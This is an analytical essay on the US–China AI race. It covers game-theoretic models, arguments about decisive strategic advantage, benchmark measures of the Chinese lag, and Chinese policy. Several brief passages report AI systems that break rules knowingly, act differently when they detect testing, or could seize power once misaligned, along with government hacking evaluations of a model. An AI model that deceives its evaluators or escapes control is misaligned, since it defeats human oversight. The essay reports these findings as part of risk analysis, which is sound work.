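The optimist believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The pessimist believes it is in a stag hunt and would hold back if the optimist did. But it knows the optimist will race, and it expects a payoff of −1.8 from racing too and −2.6 from holding back. It therefore races as well, even though it puts the chance of disaster at one in five.

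The two countries disagree about the technology, but neither has misread the other, so this is not the perceptual dilemma that Plous described. They would still race even if they gave each other complete and honest accounts of what they want. The optimist would race even if the pessimist promised to stop, because racing alone is the best outcome in the optimist's column.

Both countries race whether q is really 20% or 2%. If it is 20%, the right-hand column gives the actual payoffs for both countries, and the optimist has mistaken a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. It values racing alone at 0.8, but the actual payoff is −1. If q is 2%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the pessimist has mistaken it for a stag hunt.

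The pessimist could try to persuade the optimist that AI is more dangerous than the optimist thinks, but partial success may not change the optimist's choice. The optimist's estimate of the risk has to pass 10% before its choice changes. If the estimate rose from 2% to 8%, racing alone would still be worth 0.2.

An enforced treaty could also work, since even the optimist prefers joint restraint to a joint race. But the optimist gains only 0.18 from it, a tenth of what the pessimist gains, so it will accept only much smaller drawbacks. Inspections tend to expose military secrets, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that this is why arms control is rare. If inspections lowered each country's payoff by 0.3, only the pessimist would sign.

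### How the published models reach their answers

Several papers address which game the AI race is, and their titles seem to contradict each other directly. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind, then revise its payoffs in three steps.

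| After this step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advocates' starting point** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Count the dangers of a joint race** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Doubt that the winner will dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| **Add the gains from cooperation** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first step rests on a list of ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could seize power. Even if the AI did what its owners wanted, they could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers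 have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

This argument is reasonable, but it can't change the game while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it only to P. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when T drops below R. They leave T at 4, even though most of the dangers they list would also threaten a country that raced alone.

The second step lowers T to 3, the same as R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint if the rival restrains itself (3 each) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will restrain itself would therefore race.

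So the stag hunt depends on the third step, which raises R to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise it because they think countries that cooperate, for instance on safety research and on checking each other's compliance, would reduce the danger more than countries that merely refrained from racing. That is probably true, but raising R for this reason builds part of the solution into the payoffs, and they don't try to estimate how likely such cooperation is. They wouldn't have needed this step if they had also lowered T to account for the dangers of racing, because the game would already have been a stag hunt with T at 2 and R at 3.

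They also mention that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, but don't pursue the point. If they had, P might have fallen below S, which would have made this a harmony game.

In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, joint restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2. Their payoffs put the tipping point at 89%, so a country would hold back unless it thought its rival was more than 89% likely to race. They conclude that methods for checking on a rival could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. This conclusion depends on the size of the 10, and their arguments support the order of the payoffs much better than the sizes. They also say that a country needs less trust as joint restraint becomes better relative to a joint race, but the formula for p* compares joint restraint with racing *alone*. If racing alone was nearly as good as joint restraint, a country would still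 need a great deal of trust, even if a joint race would be dreadful.

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, has published two models that do find a dilemma, though the first finds one only under a condition. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets A. The loser gets B, which is smaller but still positive, since it can use the technology too. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. Before that cost, a country that accelerates alone can expect to gain

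G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than the cost c, and a stag hunt if c is greater than G. For example, if A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, then G is 1.8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a stag hunt when c is 3. In that stag hunt, a country holds back as long as the chance that its rival accelerates is below 1 − G/c, or 40%.

This is much the same result as q*, with c replacing the expected loss from catastrophe. But restraint is milder here, since countries slow down rather than stop. AGI arrives whatever they choose, and the slower route carries none of the cost c. Harmony is also impossible in this model, because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger.

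Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. In one version, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. If the pace makes no difference to what they earn along the way, their condition for restraint reduces to

c > a × G

where a is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A cheat gets only one round's head start before the other side follows. So the prisoner's dilemma with G = 1.8 and c = 1 no longer forces a race if a is below about 56%. Restraint is easiest when AGI is far away and each side quickly notices what the other is doing. It is harder if the faster country also earns more before AGI arrives, which seems likely for a technology that companies are already selling.

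Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions as something a later model could add. The example of the optimist and the pessimist shows that this could matter a lot, because one of them could believe that the model's conditions for restraint don't hold even when they do.

Root (2026) begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with a breakthrough, and each makes the rivalry worse. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can ease the rivalry. Root's final version adds risks that build up over time, such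 as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation.

The models' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. In these models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from racing is small compared with the prize, and a stag hunt, or at least a game with some room for cooperation, if the harm is large enough. The mathematics alone can't determine which case describes the world.

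### The case that the winner would take everything

The prize is largest if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread this idea with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote him as expecting superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei hopes that democracies' military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Under his plan, the democracies would use bargaining as well as force, sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported them.

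The main argument for such an advantage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI companies rely on coding agents. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a country six months behind would be behind by about five years of ordinary progress, which is a large gap in military technology.

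It is less clear what the leader would do with those five years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible wonder weapon that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. It cites a comparison in which the sole owner of superintelligence is "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Rendall and colleagues review other analysts who worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through.

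Aschenbrenner also argues that racing could make the winner *safer*, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. In the model, a lead lowers q. If it halved q from 12% to 6%, T would rise from −0.2 to 0.4 and a stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is a better argument than the slogan about China. But it requires a lead long enough to allow a slowdown, a government willing to slow down, and a China that watches the lead grow without attacking. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

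### The case for doubting it

Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues that even if some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage, the United States might not be able to build it soon enough to justify the effort. Being much stronger than an opponent also doesn't guarantee success. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three.

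Mateusz also brings up North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. This is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain from conquering the island. Vietnam is a better one, although even there the United States was not fighting for its own survival.

For a decisive advantage, the leader also has to be far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and point out that level 30 might defeat level 15 without being able to defeat level 29. The leader may then never get the gap it needs, because catching up is easier than pushing forward. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns at the frontier, while followers can train their models on the leader's outputs. (How large the gap has been so far is a matter of measurement.)

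Even a large gap in software might not become a gap in military power for some time. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity changed armies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from them that AI is rather unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, a country needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and someone has to build them. Fearon similarly points out that a brilliant idea must still get through procurement and production. I find no mention of

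 a figure for the delay in either argument as these authors report it, and a delay of two years would mean something very different from one of twenty.

Nuclear weapons set an even higher bar. As Katzke and Futerman note, the United States might win an all-out war with China but still would not risk losing a major city to do it. An attacker therefore needs to destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. If a first strike had a 98% chance of destroying each of 50 warheads, independently, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one survived. The odds might be better with a cyberattack on the chain of command, which could disable all the warheads at once, but the attacker would have to be very sure that it had worked.

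Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, which by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They have a point, but it doesn't help either side much, because if humans can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, they can't be confident that it would defeat a nuclear deterrent or that it wouldn't.

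A rival could also steal the winning model. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run stolen models.

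Better security would protect the lead, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also give a rival more reason to attack. A country that can't copy a decisive weapon may try to destroy it before it is finished, by sabotage or by striking data centres. The risk of such an attack could change the game on its own. The optimist in the earlier example valued racing alone at 0.8. If nuclear war were as bad as losing control of AI, a chance of just over 8% that racing alone led to war would bring that value below 0.

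Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, at least while officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. Sabotage may also only cause a delay, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to eventually remove the need for large, vulnerable data centres.

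### How the size of the prize changes the game

Suppose a government thinks that winning the race has a one-in-five chance of giving it a decisive advantage, and that winning without one is worth a tenth as much. W then falls from 1 to 0.28, and with D still at −9, the threshold falls from 10% to 3%. Many people who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the threshold is 10% would have to conclude that it isn't one when the threshold is 3%.

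But people who doubt the prize often doubt the danger too. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, may think that catastrophe is very unlikely and that even the loser will benefit. If W = 0.3, L = 0.1 and q = 0.1%, a joint race is worth about 0.19 to each side and joint restraint is worth 0, so the game is a deadlock. The game becomes a stag hunt only for someone who thinks that the prize is modest and the danger is serious. This position is coherent, and Mateusz defends it by arguing that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation but not to give its owner control of the world.

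Katzke and Futerman instead connect a large prize with a large danger. They think AI would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be the worst to lose control of. Whoever controlled it could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

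I think the connection is real, but it does not guarantee that the game is a stag hunt. If believing in decisive advantage raised q from 8% to 20% and tripled W, racing alone would be worth 0.6, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these quantities can be measured. Testers can try to steal a company's models and see how far they get. Researchers can track how much AI speeds up AI research and whether the returns are diminishing. They can also count the drones a country builds and estimate the gap between the leading developers, which affects each side's chance of winning.

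The chance of losing control is harder to estimate. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules and others that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. These findings should raise an estimate of 0.1%, but they aren't enough to tell 5% from 15%, because nobody knows how well they carry over to much more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no decisive evidence can exist before those systems do. A government that puts q* at 10% needs to be able to tell 5% from 15%, though one that puts it at 1% may not.

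Probably no one can test in advance how superintelligence would affect nuclear deterrence. Governments can study how well their submarines hide from today's sensors, but not from sensors that nobody has invented.

No experiment can determine how a government should weigh the harm of catastrophe against the benefit of victory. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Some Americans during the Cold War took the opposite view, that they were "better dead than Red". Two governments with these attitudes could agree on every forecast about AI and still be playing different games, because they would assign different payoffs to the same outcomes.

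## How close are Chinese developers to American ones?

In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models on the market. Press reports that year put the gap at 6%, 3% and up to nine months, and some commentators said it had closed. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests and dates, and one is a forecast.

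### Percentages

The 6% and 3% figures both come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, which compares the top Chinese and American scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It reached 3% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. A Chinese account of the October report, 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), gives the scores behind the 3% figure. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of Anthropic's score.

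This doesn't mean that DeepSeek had covered 97% of the distance to the frontier, since its model also lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy to separate good models from very good ones. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks, and the gap varied widely. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, which makes DeepSeek's score 55% lower.

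So it isn't surprising that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence found one of 9%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes both organisations without mentioning the difference. Bloomberg's series follows one kind of measurement over time, so it is useful for showing the trend, which is clearly in China's favour.

### Months

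A lag in months is easier to interpret. It measures how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

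CAISI uses a similar method, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A hard task therefore tells the testers more about two strong models than an easy one does. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

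The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI shows the gap widening while an independent index shows it roughly constant. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also finds a lag, though a smaller one. NDTV reports that the institute puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

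Nobody had measured the nine-month gap that looks like a sharp reversal of this trend. The figure comes from a November headline about what export controls and other American restrictions might do (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). A day earlier, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model. Its rival Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. If that happens, the gap could well reach nine months, which would still be within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

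### One model, several gaps

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the reaction shows how much the apparent gap between Chinese and American developers depends on the choice of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. Within days, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), worked out how far K3 lagged on two broader indexes. Government testers soon added results on hacking.

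| Test of Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|
| **Web page design** | Ahead of every American model |
| **Artificial Analysis index** | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| **Epoch Capabilities Index** | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| **Full takeover of a target program** | 0 of 41 attempts, against an average of 20 of 41 for the top models |

The two indexes disagree partly because they weight tests differently. Tests of short coding problems and of AI agents, where K3 is strongest, make up 58% of the index from Artificial Analysis, a model-testing firm. Epoch's index gives more weight to results on hard tests, and K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. scaling01 therefore regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

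The Epoch figure is also rough. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models that came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before it. The margin of error is 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI has measured the frontier improving by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals almost four months of progress.

The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides the takeover test, the testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these scores are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of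 them could do to a real company.

The right measure depends on what one thinks the race is about. The Artificial Analysis index is a reasonable guide to a race for customers. The hacking results, in which K3 was far behind, matter more to someone who thinks the first superintelligence could disable an enemy's command and control. For an intelligence explosion, the important skill is AI research, and the evidence there is mixed. K3 is weak at hard mathematics but matches the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster.

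A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. At the average pace since 2024, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The gap in months is probably shorter now because the best models have been improving faster. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that "the months are denser now" in *On Kimi K3*, where he put K3 about six months behind.

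### What the tests miss

Testers can measure only the models they can access. Anthropic's employees were using a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.AI releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The gap between the companies' best internal models is therefore probably longer than the gap between their released ones, perhaps by a month or more.

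Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests, some of which nobody outside the agency had seen, it matched one that was eight months old. Tuning may not explain all of that six-month difference, since DeepSeek chose which results to publish and may have left out subjects in which V4 Pro was weak. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks for K3 likewise has nothing on hacking, biology or long documents.

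Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. A country with a slightly worse model but ten times the chips might do far more with its model than a rival could with the better one. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek's low prices hardly matter while it lacks the chips to serve many customers.

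But the chip shortage has made Chinese companies efficient. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By October, the successor to V4 Pro was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### Distillation

Some of China's progress comes from distilling American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this wasn't the only explanation for China's progress.

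The 凤凰网 article on the 3% gap dismisses accusations of distillation as groundless. But according to scaling01, Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation attacks to Chinese companies.

It is unclear how much distillation helps. scaling01 attributes at least some of the Chinese models' gains to it, but says nobody outside the companies knows its exact extent. Interconnects doubts that it explains much. Z.AI credits its progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company cannot copy the practice tasks, or the systems that run them, from a rival's answers.

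The best evidence that distillation matters comes from a person familiar with Z.AI's delayed flagship model, who told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. But this is one anonymous source on one model, and in the same week Z.AI released another model that it says performs like systems three or four times as large. Distillation probably speeds up Chinese developers without being essential to them.

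### Who has misjudged the gap?

Executives and officials have sometimes overestimated the gap and sometimes underestimated it. In early 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that China was at least two years behind (Fortune, 2024), but Epoch's index has never shown a gap of more than 14 months. A year later, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models by the end of 2025, which it did not do by Epoch's measure. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has called China "nanoseconds behind" (quoted in TheWhiteBox). Huang would like to sell more chips there, so he has a motive to argue that export controls aren't working.

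American officials were more accurate. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the United States led China by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI's latest figure at the time was eight months and the British one was four to seven, so Sacks overestimated the lead only slightly, if at all.

The largest errors about the gap came just after a surprise. On the day K3 came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then declared that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Of the available measures, web design scores could support that claim, but not Epoch's index or the hacking tests. In October Zhang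 Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months and said that before DeepSeek's breakthrough it had been two to three years. Both figures fall outside the range Epoch has recorded, so Zhang greatly overstated how far China had caught up.

Jervis observed that dramatic events distort what leaders believe about a rival, and this seems to be happening here. The lag shrinks suddenly whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, and that is when people pay attention. It then grows again as American companies release theirs.

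### Does a close race favour a deal?

One argument is that near-parity should make a deal more attractive, because each side is more likely to lose a close race. The earlier model partly supports this. In the earlier example (W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and q = 2%), a favourite with a 90% chance of winning had no use for a treaty, but it prefers joint restraint once its chance falls below 59%. If Washington concludes from the closeness of the race that it could easily lose, a treaty that used to look pointless becomes worth signing.

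But while a closer race makes the leader keener on a treaty, it makes the follower less keen. With a 10% chance of winning, China would value a joint race at about −0.96 and would strongly prefer a treaty. In an even race, it would gain only 0.18 from the treaty. If it expected the United States to race anyway, its gain from joining in would also rise as the race got closer, from about 0.2 to about 1. The best time for an agreement may be when the leader fears losing and the follower still doubts that it can win. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models reportedly put their chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at "20% or less", so some important people in China may have that doubt.

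Parity also doesn't change the temptation to cheat on a treaty. Either side would still get a payoff of 0.8 by racing alone, so they would need a way to enforce the treaty.

The measured lag isn't enough to estimate either side's chance of winning, which also depends on how long the race lasts. A five-month lead could decide a race that ended next spring, but it would matter much less than chips, talent and luck in a race that lasted another ten years.

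### Does only a lead leave time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the grounds that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. A government considering a pause for this purpose needs to know how long China would take to reach the current American level, whereas the usual lag measures how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. scaling01 estimated that China would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, in March 2027, with a plausible range from late December to the middle of June. By that estimate, if American developers had stopped when K3 came out, China would have needed nearly eight months to catch up, although K3's lag by the usual measure was only about five.

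A pause would also slow China down, because its developers would have no newer American models to learn from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the real issue is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Suppose that a share s of China's progress depends on continued American progress. A forward gap of g months then lasts

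g / (1 − s)

months during a pause. With g = 8, the pause could last about 11 months if s is a quarter, and 16 if s is a half. (This is slightly generous, since Chinese developers could go on learning from existing American models for a while.) mtslive, in *America First*, similarly expects that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. An official who thinks that distillation is the main reason China has kept up should therefore be *less* worried about a pause than one who thinks China would manage alone. In practice, people who complain most about distillation often want to go faster.

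A lead does give the United States time, but racing hasn't made the lead grow. American companies have had far more computing power than Chinese ones since 2023, yet they have never been more than 14 months ahead. Their rivals can learn from every model they release. Holding China back may work better, and the Council on Foreign Relations partly credits chip controls for what it calls a seven-month lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter controls in July. But if Chinese leaders fear American domination, such controls could confirm that fear, as in the spiral model. A lead gained this way might also make China less willing to wait while the United States used it to work on safety.

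### Does a close rival make the pressure real?

Chinese developers are close enough that the United States can't stop alone for long without losing its lead, so the familiar defence of racing is partly true. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies carried on, China would almost certainly take the lead, even if half of China's progress depended on American progress.

The same measurements undermine the stronger claim that the United States can't slow down at all. A two-month delay would use up about a quarter of its eight-month lead. Only the Artificial Analysis index put K3 close enough for the United States to lose its lead through such a delay, and that index is a poor measure of military power. An official who took the headlines of July 2026 literally would have wrongly concluded that even a short delay was too risky. This matters because Washington was then debating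 how to release Anthropic's newest models safely, and Fortune suggested that K3 might lead the government to loosen its controls so that American companies could stay ahead.

A small gap between Chinese and American developers also can't make the race a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold q* comes from comparing the payoff of racing alone with the payoff of joint restraint, and neither payoff depends on how far behind the rival is. Stopping alone is worse when a close rival keeps going, but that is also true in a stag hunt. Benchmarks can show how soon China could catch up, but not whether it would keep going if the United States stopped.

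## Is China racing for the same goal?

Chinese developers can be a few months behind American ones without pursuing the same goal. A company that wants to sell AI to factories and hospitals needs much the same models as one that wants to build superintelligence, so we can't infer a company's goal from its models' test scores. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that people in China mostly don't describe AI in those terms. Ó hÉigeartaigh does think, however, that AI could plausibly let a leader make its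 advantage permanent one day.

In September 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* in The Wire China. They compared the American story of a race with Chinese policy documents, the views of government advisers and state funding. They found that most of the influential advisers saw today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

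A government racing to AGI would probably name it as a goal, spend far more than ordinary industrial policy requires, concentrate scarce chips in a few big projects and keep the work secret. Stated aims are the weakest of these signs, because a government wouldn't announce a secret project and might boast of one it doesn't have. Spending and chips are better evidence, since large data centres are expensive and hard to hide.

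### What Chinese officials have to deliver

American fears go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan did not lead to a single national project. According to *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025), a study of Chinese companies, the central government gave its approval and left most of the work to local governments and favoured private companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Local officials have political reasons to carry out such initiatives, and some of the AI adoption that companies report is probably meant to please these officials.

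The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to get AI into every industry, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. For example, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI plan of a very large city in the south-west, aims for more than 90% take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030, and a core AI industry worth 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion). Such targets are better evidence of Chinese priorities than speeches, because somebody has to meet them.

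In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, slightly weakens that finding. It is the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). Under the plan, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious phrasing to mean that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. The plan is also long, with 62 chapters in EUCLERA's English translation, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, so a mention of AGI doesn't by itself show that it is a priority.

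Most of the plan's content on AI is about using it. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment first and treating AI as a general-purpose technology. The draft told officials to "seize the commanding heights of artificial intelligence industry applications", as translated by the financial news service Wallstreetcn (2026). But the draft also promised to improve the "new type of national system", Chinese officials' term for mobilising the country's resources behind key technologies. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) lists high-performance AI chips, new model architectures and core algorithms among the research priorities. A government that wanted AGI would fund all of these, but so would one that wanted to stop depending on American chips, and this is the first five-year plan since Washington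 restricted their export.

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese term for AGI means. Transformer points out that 通用人工智能 translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much more modest. The newsletter High Capacity finds that local governments use it almost interchangeably with plain "AI", as Beijing's city government did in a 2023 policy on computing power, data, models and applications. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the supposed difference between the Chinese and English terms is a myth. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents, that writers used the two terms interchangeably, and that many put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

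Both observations could be correct, because officials can use the proper word for AGI loosely. In that case, the phrase in the Five-Year Plan is weak evidence for either view.

### Money and chips

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI by the American method would need. Chinese policy has instead been to supply more computing power and data to companies large and small. The twelfth chapter of the government's Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) covers this subject, under a title about supplying computing power efficiently. China also passed a law in April 2025 that promised private businesses stronger rights, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke read as a sign of looser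 state control.

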